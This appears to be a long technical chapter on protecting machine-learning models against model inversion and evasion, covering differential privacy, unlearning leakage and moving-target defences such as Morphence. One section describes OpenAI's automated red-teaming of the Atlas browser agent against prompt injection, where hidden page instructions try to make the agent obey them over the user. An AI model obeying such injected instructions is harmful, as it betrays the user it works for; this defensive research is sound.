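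DP-SGD limits what an attacker can learn from the training process as well as from the finished model. Hayes and colleagues explain that the usual calculation of this limit assumes the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every training step and knows every record but one. A real attacker usually has much less information, so the true leakage may be well below the calculated limit.

The limit doesn't cover the original photographs on the company's disk or another model trained on them without differential privacy. If the company releases several differentially private models trained on the same photographs, the privacy losses add up.

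### What the limit means for reconstruction

Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can tell whether a photograph was in the training data. This also limits reconstruction, because an attacker who can reconstruct a photograph accurately can tell whether it was in the data. The limit on reconstruction should be stronger, since the attacker has to learn much more than a yes-or-no answer.

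Balle and colleagues studied an attacker who knows the model's parameters, the training algorithm and every training record except one. To attack ordinary classifiers, they trained many copies of the model, each with a different image in place of the missing record, and then trained another network to work out the missing image from a model's parameters. The method reconstructed individual CIFAR-10 photographs from a classifier with 55,000 parameters, even when the training data included 50,000 other photographs. It failed when the attacker didn't know the random numbers from which training started.

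Training the classifiers with DP-SGD stopped this attack with almost no loss of accuracy, even at a large ε. Against a handwritten-digit classifier trained with strong privacy, the attack still produced realistic digits, but they were the wrong ones.

One failed attack doesn't show that every attack would fail, so Balle and colleagues also proved a general limit. Let κ be the probability that the attacker could guess the record well enough without seeing the model. If the training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, the probability of success with the model is at most

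κ e^ε.

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a training photograph of a car with a four-digit number plate. An attacker with no other information has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the plate. The table compares this attacker with one who has narrowed a record down to ten equally likely candidates.

| ε | Limit for ten candidates | Limit for 10,000 number plates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.011% |
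| 1 | 27% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 74% | 0.074% |
| 4 | None | 0.55% |
| 8 | None | 30% |

The less the attacker knows beforehand, the larger ε can be. If the attacker knows nothing about a record except a limit on its overall size, the theory permits an ε that grows with the amount of data in the record. This is a poor reason to choose a large ε for face recognition, because the attacker's generator already encodes in detail what faces look like. The same kind of knowledge is why deleting most of the pixels in faces before training failed to protect them. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) similarly cautions that a limit on reconstruction means little unless one also knows how well the attacker could guess without the model.

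Hayes and colleagues derived a tighter limit for DP-SGD from its actual settings. They tested it with an attacker who has ten candidates and sees every noisy gradient. The attacker subtracts the contribution of the known records, computes the gradient each candidate would have produced, and picks the candidate whose gradients best match what remains.

At ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit was about 20% when each training step used 1% of the records and about 35% when it used nearly all of them. The attack reached about 15% and 32%, compared with 10% for guessing. The limits are therefore close to what an attacker can achieve, and two models with the same ε can differ considerably in how much they reveal. A developer who cares mainly about reconstruction should calculate its probability directly rather than rely on ε alone.

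### Protecting a photograph and protecting a person

All these limits apply to one record, which in the face classifier is one photograph. Zhang and colleagues' private set had 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people, an average of 30 each. If the training satisfies ε = 1 for each photograph with δ = 0, the guarantee for a person's 30 photographs together is only ε = 30. The attacker's odds could then shift by a factor of about 10 trillion, which is no protection in practice. To reach ε = 1 for the whole person this way, the company would need an ε of about 0.033 for each photograph.

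A more direct solution is person-level privacy, in which the two datasets in the definition differ by everything one person contributed. The algorithm then samples people instead of photographs, combines each person's gradients and clips the result. This guarantee matches the threat of model inversion, since the attacker wants a person's likeness, whichever photograph it comes from.

Person-level privacy is hard to reconcile with a classifier that has a separate label for each person, because it requires the model to behave in almost the same way whether or not any one person's photographs were used in training. Suppose that a model trained without any photographs of person 412 would label a new photograph of them "person 412" one time in 1,000. At a person-level ε of 1, a model trained with their photographs could do so at most 2.7 times in 1,000. Recognising them 90% of the time would require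 an ε of at least 6.8.

A system that only judges whether two photographs show the same person avoids this conflict, because it can learn from photographs of people it will never have to identify. The company would still have to store a reference photograph, or numbers derived from one, for everyone it wants to recognise, and private training doesn't protect that stored data.

When a class contains many people, even person-level privacy lets the model learn the features they share, such as how a diseased lung looks on a chest X-ray, and an attacker can still recover those features.

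The difference between records and classes helps explain a result from Zhang and colleagues, who reported that standard private training did little to hinder their attack. They had difficulty training useful private face recognition models, so they tested the attack on handwritten digits instead. At ε = 0.1 the attack still did better than a version that relied only on public images, and it sometimes worked better at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 1. Their explanation is that a model that learns less about individual examples may learn the general features of a class better.

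The attack's success is consistent with the differential privacy guarantee. The private dataset had about 34,000 images of five digits, or nearly 7,000 per digit, and the attack recovered the general shape of a digit, which hardly depends on any one image. The test therefore shows that record-level privacy doesn't hide what a class looks like. This is a serious warning for face recognition, where each class is a person, but the test doesn't measure how well person-level privacy would work.

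### Warfarin and the price of a private model

A model trained with differential privacy can do harm by being less accurate. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied this risk in models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little warfarin can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose depends partly on two genes. The researchers trained linear models on data from 2,644 patients and kept data from another 853 for testing.

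The attacker knows a patient's correct dose and some background, such as age, height, weight and race, and wants to learn the patient's variant of a gene called VKORC1. The attacker runs the possible combinations of missing details through the model, giving a combination more weight if it is common in the population and if the model's prediction is close to the patient's dose. The attacker then chooses the variant with the greatest total weight. Against models with little or no privacy, this method identified the correct variant up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing from how common the variants are.

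The researchers then trained private versions and simulated a 90-day clinical trial. The model chose each simulated patient's starting dose, and the rest of the treatment followed doctors' usual rules for blood tests and dose changes. At ε of 1 or less, attackers could no longer accurately predict the gene using the private linear models. But at ε of 5 or less, the risk of death, stroke or bleeding rose to as much as 1.26 times that of ordinary care, which gives everyone the same starting dose. Private models showed signs of a benefit only at ε of 20 or more, where they did little to protect patients' genetic information.

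The trade-off depends heavily on the method. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, used data from the same patients but trained the model normally, with a penalty on large coefficients, and added noise once at the end. This gave accurate models even at ε = 0.1. The large errors in 2014 therefore came largely from the algorithms available then rather than from differential privacy itself.

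The more accurate models were also easier to invert. At ε = 0.2, the older method had a mean squared error of 22.57, and the attack was right 35% of the time, no better than guessing. The new method cut the error to 1.82, and the attack's accuracy rose to 45%. More training data had a similar effect. With ε fixed at 0.5, using 90% of the data instead of 10% reduced the error from 5.05 to 2.9 and raised the attack's accuracy from 36% to 40%.

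Wu and colleagues explain that differential privacy is a property of the training process, while model inversion exploits the trained model. A model that predicts doses well must reflect the link between the gene and the dose. An attacker can use that link against any patient whose dose they know, including patients who gave the researchers no data. In the original study, the attack on the ordinary model was only about four percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. Differential privacy is meant to remove this gap, and at small ε the researchers saw no clear difference between the two groups.

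*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) reports a more encouraging result on the warfarin data: moderate noise on the parameters meaningfully protects against inference of the gene while keeping the error satisfactory. The results are compatible if they measure different things. The 2022 analysis compares the models that would result from each of three possible gene types in the private data, so it measures what the data add to the model. It doesn't rule out inferences from the general link between gene and dose.

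Fredrikson and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting who can use the model may be the best defence when that link is too sensitive to reveal.

### What private training costs now

Developers can reduce the loss of accuracy by starting from a model trained on public data. Hayes and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and privately trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. The best non-private version reached 93.9% accuracy, while the private versions reached 91.3% at ε = 100, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 61.9% at ε = 1. In this experiment, privacy strong enough to make a yes-or-no guess about the training data difficult still greatly reduced accuracy.

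Private training of this kind protects only the data used in the last stage. If the earlier data include personal information, the model may already have memorised it, and later private training doesn't erase it. *VaultGemma* (2025), a report from Google, warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, was therefore trained with differential privacy from the start. It learned from the same 13 trillion tokens of text as an earlier Google model, Gemma 2. Each of the 100,000 training steps used a batch of about 518,000 passages, which kept the noise small compared with the total gradient. Training ran on 2,048 specialised chips and satisfied ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At its release, VaultGemma was the largest openly available language model trained entirely with differential privacy, although a billion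 parameters is small by current standards.

The team compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a newer non-private model of about the same size, and with the much older GPT-2.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

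The VaultGemma team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Private training may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses an older design and training recipe than Gemma 3.

The general knowledge score fell the most in relative terms. This would be expected if many facts appear in only a few passages, because the algorithm can't distinguish a rare fact from a private detail. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines a related problem, the tendency of differentially private models to produce false statements.

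The VaultGemma team checked for memorised text by running the usual 50-token continuation test on about a million passages from the training data. They found no exact matches and no near matches with up to 10% of the text changed. Every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount. The result supports the guarantee, but the test would miss passages reworded by the model, a kind of leak that Barbero and colleagues found in other models.

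VaultGemma's guarantee also applies only to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, and a long document can take up several. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate record. For a letter that fits in one sequence but appears seven times, ε could be as high as 14. The stated ε provides no meaningful guarantee for someone whose name and address appear on hundreds of web pages, though the developers also filtered out some personal information before training.

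### Who sets the limit and who checks it

The developer normally chooses both ε and the unit of protection, and a small ε can make a weak guarantee look strong. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit*, a chapter in a book for practitioners, notes that the unit in real systems may not correspond to a person, which makes the guarantee harder to interpret.

*Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a data release that protected individual user actions to add less noise. Its developers set the noise so that 99% of users got a chosen level of protection for everything they had done, which left the most active 1% with less protection. Under this rule, adding inactive users to the data would weaken the guarantees for everyone, because more of the active users would then end up in the less protected 1%.

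Even with a sensible unit, the published ε can be wrong. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best, and that choice can reveal something about the records. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by choosing their settings either without looking at the data or with a separate private procedure. The calculation of ε also assumes that the algorithm draws its batches at random, so the result may not apply if a developer shuffles the records and works through them in order. The VaultGemma team used a sampling method that allows fixed-size batches and matched their accounting to it.

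Software can break the guarantee in a less obvious way, by rounding the noise. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so noise that should be able to take any value can take only some values. The gaps between those values can reveal the number the noise was supposed to hide. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a reading list for a course on differential privacy, lists published attacks on implementations with this weakness.

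Nobody can calculate ε from the finished parameters alone, since it depends on how the developer produced them, but an auditor can test whether a claimed value is too low. The auditor picks a record, trains many models, half with it and half without it, and uses a membership inference attack to guess which models had the record. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, an attack can be right at most 73% of the time. If the auditor is reliably right 95% of the time, the true ε must be at least 2.9, so a developer who claimed 1 has an error in either the calculation or the software.

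Passing an audit proves much less than failing one, because a better attack might have succeeded. Hayes and colleagues note that the best possible membership inference attacks are known, which makes them useful for audits, while earlier reconstruction attacks were far from optimal. Audits that retrain a model many times are also impractical for a model as expensive to train as VaultGemma.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) can help buyers decide what to ask. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version in March 2025. In its announcement, NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database, and says that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well.

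The guidelines are for managers, engineers and policymakers. According to NIST's presentation of the draft, readers have to consider every aspect of a guarantee, not just ε. The guidelines are advice and don't certify that a product works, nor do they explain how to implement differential privacy. In a public comment on the draft, Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) welcomed the spread of differential privacy but pointed to many open questions about how to use it effectively.

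For the face classifier, a useful claim would include whether the guarantee covers a photograph or a person, the values of ε and δ for that unit, and which earlier training data the guarantee excludes. An independent reviewer would need access to the code and training records to check the claim.

### Does private training make evasion easier?

Differential privacy gives a guarantee about changes to the training dataset, so it doesn't cover evasion, in which an attacker makes a small change to an input, such as a photograph, to fool the model.

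There is reason to expect private training to make models less robust. Torp and colleagues found that three other defences against model inversion reduced both leakage and robustness. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, they estimated that each percentage-point reduction in leakage came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of accuracy on altered photographs, depending on the size of the alteration. But those defences don't clip gradients or add noise to them, so private training might not follow the same pattern.

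Lower accuracy on ordinary photographs also limits accuracy under attack, because an attacker can always leave a photograph unchanged. The private CIFAR-10 model with ε = 1 recognised 61.9% of ordinary images, so its accuracy under attack can't exceed 61.9%.

Some experiments on image classifiers found that private models were easier to fool than ordinary ones, while others found that careful choices of clipping limit and learning rate, together with pretraining on public data, could close the gap and sometimes reverse it. Differential privacy therefore probably doesn't always make a model less robust, but a developer can't assume that a private model is as robust as the one it replaces. The noise in private training can also make a model's gradients hard to follow, so testing with a weak attack may overstate the model's robustness.

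A developer can combine robustness training with differentially private training. At each step, the algorithm alters a photograph to make the current model misclassify it, computes the gradient for the altered version, clips that gradient and adds noise as usual. The privacy guarantee still holds because each altered photograph depends only on the original and the current parameters. But the accuracy losses and extra computation from the two methods add up. The combination also can't give a face classifier strong person-level privacy, because the model still has to recognise each person it was trained to identify.

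## Changing the model's parameters often

The last of the three measures is to replace the model before an attacker can complete the attack. The reinforcement-driven attack of Han and colleagues needs about 40,000 answers from the model to learn what person 412 looks like. If the company with the face classifier deploys a new version after 10,000 answers, the agent has been learning from scores that the new version may not give.

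The faster an attacker can query the model, the more often the company has to change its parameters. Under the limit of 1,000 queries a day described earlier, a monthly update would interrupt an attacker who has one account. To interrupt an attacker with a hundred accounts, the company would have to update the model about three times a day.

Security engineers call changing a system often a moving-target defence. They have long used it in networks and operating systems, for instance by placing programs at unpredictable addresses in memory. *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) applies it to machine learning because anyone who has fooled a fixed model once can keep fooling it in the same way.

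Updating the parameters helps only if it changes whatever the attacker was exploiting. A developer can retrain on the same data from a new random start, train on new data, rotate among several models, or train the model to resist newly discovered attacks. Researchers have tested these changes mostly against evasion attacks.

### Retraining on the same data or on new data

An altered input transfers if it was made to fool one model and also fools another. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues measured transfer on Magika in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Magika is a network that helps Gmail identify the type of an attached file and choose a malware scanner for it. An attacker who changes a few bytes can make Magika misidentify the type, which sends the file to the wrong scanner. Google had published the model and Gmail was using the same parameters,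 so attackers had white-box access.

When the attacker had Magika's parameters, changing ten bytes of a file was enough to fool it 90% of the time. The researchers then gave the attacker a substitute model with the same design but trained from a different random start. Files altered to fool the substitute fooled Magika only 35% of the time.

Attackers can reduce this apparent benefit of retraining by training more substitute models. When they looked for changes that fooled all the substitutes at once, their success rate approached that of an attack on the target itself. An input that fools many separately trained models exploits something they have in common, so it would probably fool a retrained target as well. Attacks transferred less easily when the target had a different network design from the substitutes, but attackers could improve their chances by varying the substitutes' designs.

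Simple retraining was not enough, so Nasr and colleagues developed a stronger defence, which Gmail now uses. An attacker with plenty of resources has to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

Retraining on new data can change a model's parameters more than retraining from a new random start, depending on how different the data are. Developers retrain malware detectors regularly because new malware keeps appearing. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) adds adversarial training to these detectors and examines whether hardening on old samples carries over to new ones. Regular updating alone may therefore not make a detector robust. Another month of photographs of the same people from the same camera would probably change the face classifier even less.

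### Rotating among several models

Amich and Eshete's system, Morphence, uses a pool of ten models to answer queries. To build the pool, it copies a trained base model and adds random noise to each copy's parameters. It then retrains each copy on its own rotated or shifted version of the training images, so that the copies regain their accuracy without becoming too similar. It also trains some copies adversarially. Every query goes to all ten models, and the system returns the answer of the most confident one. After 1,000 queries, it replaces the pool with a new one.

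The table compares Morphence's accuracy with that of a single adversarially trained model, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. FGSM is a one-step gradient attack, Carlini–Wagner is a slower and usually stronger gradient attack, and SPSA estimates a gradient from queries.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Digits: single model | Digits: Morphence | CIFAR-10: single model | CIFAR-10: Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
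| None | – | 97.2% | 99.0% | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| FGSM | Parameters of the base model | 42.4% | 71.4% | 36.6% | 38.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Parameters of the base model | 0.0% | 97.8% | 1.3% | 40.9% |
| SPSA | Answers to queries | 59.4% | 97.8% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| FGSM | A copy trained on answers | 72.8% | 74.1% | 39.3% | 40.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | A copy trained on answers | 98.6% | 98.8% | 54.7% | 55.0% |

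The rise from 0% to 97.8% is less impressive than it looks because the attacker had the parameters of the base model but not those of the ten models that answered the queries. The attack on the single model presumably used that model's parameters. The result therefore mainly shows that Carlini–Wagner attacks transfer poorly. SPSA is a fairer test because it queries the system it attacks. Against SPSA, Morphence gained 38 percentage points on digits but fewer than four on CIFAR-10.

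Amich and Eshete also directly tested the effect of renewing the pool. They ran SPSA against the first pool and replayed the successful images on the next four. About 87% of these images no longer worked on digits, but only about 21% stopped working on CIFAR-10, so an attacker with 100 successful CIFAR-10 images would still have about 79 after an update.

The models in a pool resemble each other too closely, so attacks often transfer between them. On CIFAR-10, when the copies were retrained on the same images without adversarial training, 84% to 95% of the attacks that fooled one copy also fooled another. Rotating or shifting the images differently for each copy lowered this only to between 78% and 86%. Adversarial training for some of the copies reduced transfer further, but transfer rose again when all of them had it, because they became more alike.

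Renewing the pools also takes a lot of computation. At 1,000 queries per pool, a service with a million queries a day would need 1,000 pools, or 10,000 models, every day. Amich and Eshete prepared all five of their pools before the first query, so their experiment doesn't show whether a busy service could keep up. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) try to make such pools more practical for forecasting models by altering only randomly chosen parts of the network.

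### Attacks that finish before the model changes

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested Morphence and three other moving-target defences on detectors for Android and Windows malware. The black-box attacker saw only the detector's labels and didn't know that a moving-target defence was in use. The attacker kept adding features of harmless programs to a malicious one until the detector labelled it harmless.

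The attack succeeded on an average of 72%, 69% and 90% of the programs in three collections, across all the defences compared, including some static ones. It defeated most defences within 100 to 150 queries. Morphence changes its pool after about 1,000 queries, long after such an attack would have finished. Rashid and Such altered lists of program features rather than working programs, so a real attack would be somewhat harder.

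Some of the defences rarely changed their models. DeepMTD renews its models only when the system is idle, and MTDeep, which is supposed to choose among several models, ended up using only one. StratDef, which switches between different kinds of model, did better. Transfer attacks succeeded against it less than 1% of the time on one Android dataset, but the query attack got past it there too.

An attacker can also discover when the model changes. Rashid and Such submitted the same input to Morphence thousands of times and noted when the answer changed, which let them estimate when Morphence renews its models. An attacker who knows this can plan to finish an attack between renewals. Rashid and Such recommend using different kinds of model and changing them at random or at timed intervals, rather than after a certain number of queries, because users can influence the query count.

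Choosing a model at random for each query makes an attack less reliable, but the attacker can simply try again. On the Windows collection, a program that had fooled StratDef did so again 53% of the time on average. If each attempt at that rate is independent, at least one of five succeeds with a probability of

1 − 0.47⁵ ≈ 98%.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness can make a defence less secure than a version without it. This matters most when an attacker needs to succeed only once, as with sending a malicious attachment or opening a locked door.

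### Hardening against newly found attacks

A developer who finds an attack before attackers do can train the next version of the model to resist it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes repeating this process for Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's.

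OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to find these attacks. The attacking model sends a proposed attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses this record to revise the attack, and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over theirs.

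When the attacking model finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, concentrating on the attacks that currently work. Records of the attacks also help the company improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the agent, and other safeguards. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that this process had produced a new version of the agent, which was already running for all Atlas users.

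OpenAI reports that its attacking model found strategies that human testers had missed, but gives no success rates from before or after the update. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, the updated agent detected the attack OpenAI had used as a demonstration. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. The cycle is a sensible way to fix known weaknesses, but outsiders cannot tell how much safer it made the agent. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

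*NetGuise* (2026) gives figures for a similar contest, in which an attacker disguises network traffic so that a censor's classifier misclassifies it. In each round, the classifier trained on correctly labelled disguised traffic, and the attacker then retrained against the new classifier. The performance that the classifier regained fell from 19.6% in the first round to 10.4%, 5.6% and 3.3% in the next three. The Go program KataGo also kept losing to newly trained opponents after repeated hardening. Regular hardening is still worthwhile, because without it the old attacks would keep working.

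### The same faces after every update

Changing a model's parameters can change the mistakes that evasion exploits, but model inversion relies on what the model gets right. Every version that recognises person 412 has to respond to that person's face, so retraining on the same photographs leaves the same 1,000 people to reconstruct. An update also can't recall what has already leaked, including any likeness reconstructed from an earlier version.

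The attacker may even be able to use the old reconstructions as a starting point for attacking the new version. In the main experiments of Han and colleagues, the agent ideally settles on one face for each person, and a separate classifier recognised about 80% of the faces recovered from a ResNet-152. A retrained version of the target is also a separate classifier for the same people, so it would probably recognise most of those faces too. This is an inference from their results, since they didn't change the target during an attack.

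Changing the parameters would disrupt a half-finished attack more, because the agent's critic has learned to predict the old version's scores. But the attacker can keep the best faces so far and use a few queries to check which still score well.

The other kinds of change don't solve the problem either. New photographs give the model more information about the same people. Rotation makes the scores less consistent, so the attacker probably needs more queries. Hardening by adversarial training may even make the faces easier to recover. Only retraining without a person's photographs keeps their face out of later versions.

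### Attacking several versions together

An attacker who collects several versions of a model can reconstruct training data better than an attacker with one. Wang and Kurz (2021), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Diverse ML Models by Ensemble Inversion*, trained a generator to produce images that several classifiers all assign to the same label. The loss is averaged over the classifiers, so an image that exploits a quirk of only one of them scores poorly. The classifiers also contribute different information. Wang and Kurz mapped which parts of a photograph influenced five face classifiers trained on the same data, and the maps differed.

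Their closest test to a regularly updated model used snapshots of one handwritten-digit classifier from different points in its training. Attack accuracy was 89.8% with one snapshot, 93.2% with two and 95.0% with four. The reconstructions also came closer to real training images.

How much an attacker gains from extra versions of a model depends on what else the attacker has. Wang and Kurz trained four digit classifiers on separate quarters of the data and attacked them with the simplest form of their method. Without any public images, attack accuracy rose from 21% with one classifier to 52% with two and 80% with all four. When the attacker also had public images of handwritten letters, accuracy was already 80% with one classifier and reached only 83% with four. An attacker with a good face generator might therefore gain little from extra versions.

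In one test, five face classifiers each recognised 100 people, including ten that all five recognised. Attack accuracy for those ten was 68% with one classifier and 89% with all five. The attack on all five also used two extra loss terms, so the number of models doesn't explain the whole difference.

Wang and Kurz also found that pairs of digit classifiers gave better reconstructions when their outputs differed more. In a moving-target defence, versions should differ as much as possible to stop evasion attacks from transferring, but an attacker who combines them then learns more about the training data. The attack uses the models' gradients, so the attacker needs the parameters of every version or a good copy of each.

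### What an update reveals about the data

Comparing two versions can also expose the records that a developer added or removed between them. Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of 100 patients, which is 50.0. One patient withdraws, and the hospital publishes the new average for the other 99, which is 49.8. Neither figure gives away anyone's age, but together they show that the missing patient is

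100 × 50.0 − 99 × 49.8 = 69.8

years old. A classifier is much more complicated than an average, but an attacker can still give both versions the same inputs and study how the answers differ.

In 2020, Ahmed Salem and colleagues used such differences in a classifier's scores to infer the labels of newly added records and reconstruct the records themselves. That year, Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared language models before and after an update and recovered phrases from the added text.

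Deleting data carries the same risk. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular records from a trained model, often because someone has a legal right to have their data erased. Martin Bertran and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker who has a linear regression model's parameters from before and after a deletion can reconstruct the deleted record almost perfectly. A deletion request can therefore expose someone about whom the original model revealed very little.

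Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* that attackers rarely have both the old and new versions of a model, because developers usually delete the old one. Deletion protects the old parameters, but anyone who queried the old version may have kept its answers.

Zheng and colleagues studied an attacker who has only the new version of the model and wants to know which class the developer removed. For each label, the attacker searches for pixel values that give a high score for that label. The resulting image looks like noise, but the model's confidence in the label is usually very high unless the class has been removed. An unusually low confidence therefore shows which class is missing.

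The tests covered five unlearning methods and four datasets of small images, each with ten classes. The score is the share of classes that the attacker correctly identifies as removed or still present. The last row gives the score for always answering "still present".

| Attacker | One class removed | Three classes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Has the parameters | 98–99% | 89–91% |
| Sees only the scores | 77–78% | 74–76% |
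| Always answers "still present" | 90% | 70% |

Zheng and colleagues compare their results with 50% for random guessing. That standard is too easy when most classes are still present, because always answering "present" would be right more than half the time. Measured against that constant answer, the attack that uses parameters works well, but the attack that uses only scores does worse when one class is missing and only slightly better when three are.

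An attacker with access to the parameters could almost always identify a single removed class, even when the developer had retrained from scratch without it. Perfect deletion therefore doesn't prevent this leak. In the face classifier, the attack could reveal that person 412 had left the company or asked for deletion, but not what they look like.

### Adding up the privacy cost

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from comparing versions, but the limit gets weaker with every version trained on the same records. Suppose the company releases a new model each month, and each satisfies ε = 2 with δ = 0. One model can change the attacker's odds about a record by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. Twelve models can change them by at most

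(e²)¹² = e²⁴ ≈ 26 billion.

Under basic composition, the values of ε add up, so the guarantee for the whole year is only ε = 24. If δ isn't zero, the values of δ add up too.

Basic composition assumes the worst case in every release, but DP-SGD allows a tighter calculation. Its ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of training steps, and twelve similar training runs count as one run twelve times as long. If each run has an ε of 2, the total is about 2 × √12, or roughly 7. This is much less than the 24 given by basic composition, but still far too high to prevent confident guesses about whether a record was in the data.

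The company can instead fix one privacy budget for all the releases and divide it among them. The next table shows what this requires for a total of ε = 2. The last column uses the square-root rule to give the noise each run needs, relative to a single release.

| Updates a year | Total if each has ε = 2 | ε for each update, by basic composition | Noise by the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
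| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 × |
| 12 | 24 | 0.17 | 3.5 × |
| 52 | 104 | 0.038 | 7.2 × |
| 365 | 730 | 0.0055 | 19 × |

More noise usually makes the model less accurate. Once the company has used up the privacy budget, it has to stop training on those records, and attackers can again work against a model whose parameters don't change.

The company can save some of the budget by using each photograph only once. Each month it would start from the previous private model and train only on new photographs, so the ε for any one photograph would stay at 2. But if person 412 appears in new photographs every month, the ε for that person still adds up over the year.

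Changing the parameters without going back to the private data uses none of the privacy budget, because it is post-processing. The company could add random noise to a private model's parameters, then retrain it on public images to restore its accuracy. Morphence also adds noise to the parameters, but it then retrains on the original images, which would use more of the budget.

### Checking every version

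A test result for one version of a model may not apply to the next. Wang and Luan list continually readjusting defences after model updates as an open problem. A company that replaced a pool of ten models every month would have to check 120 models a year. Smith and colleagues needed three versions of an inversion attack to expose weaknesses that the standard one had missed, and running all three on every model would take 360 tests a year. The company would also have to test for accuracy and evasion.

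Choosing between models at random makes the tests harder to interpret, because an attack may fail only by chance. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, since a defence that responds the same way each time is easier to evaluate.

New versions can also make new mistakes. Even if average accuracy stays the same, the updated face classifier may fail to recognise an employee whom the old one recognised, so the company should check the results for each person. If the company has to restore the previous version while fixing a fault, the attacks that worked on that version will work again.
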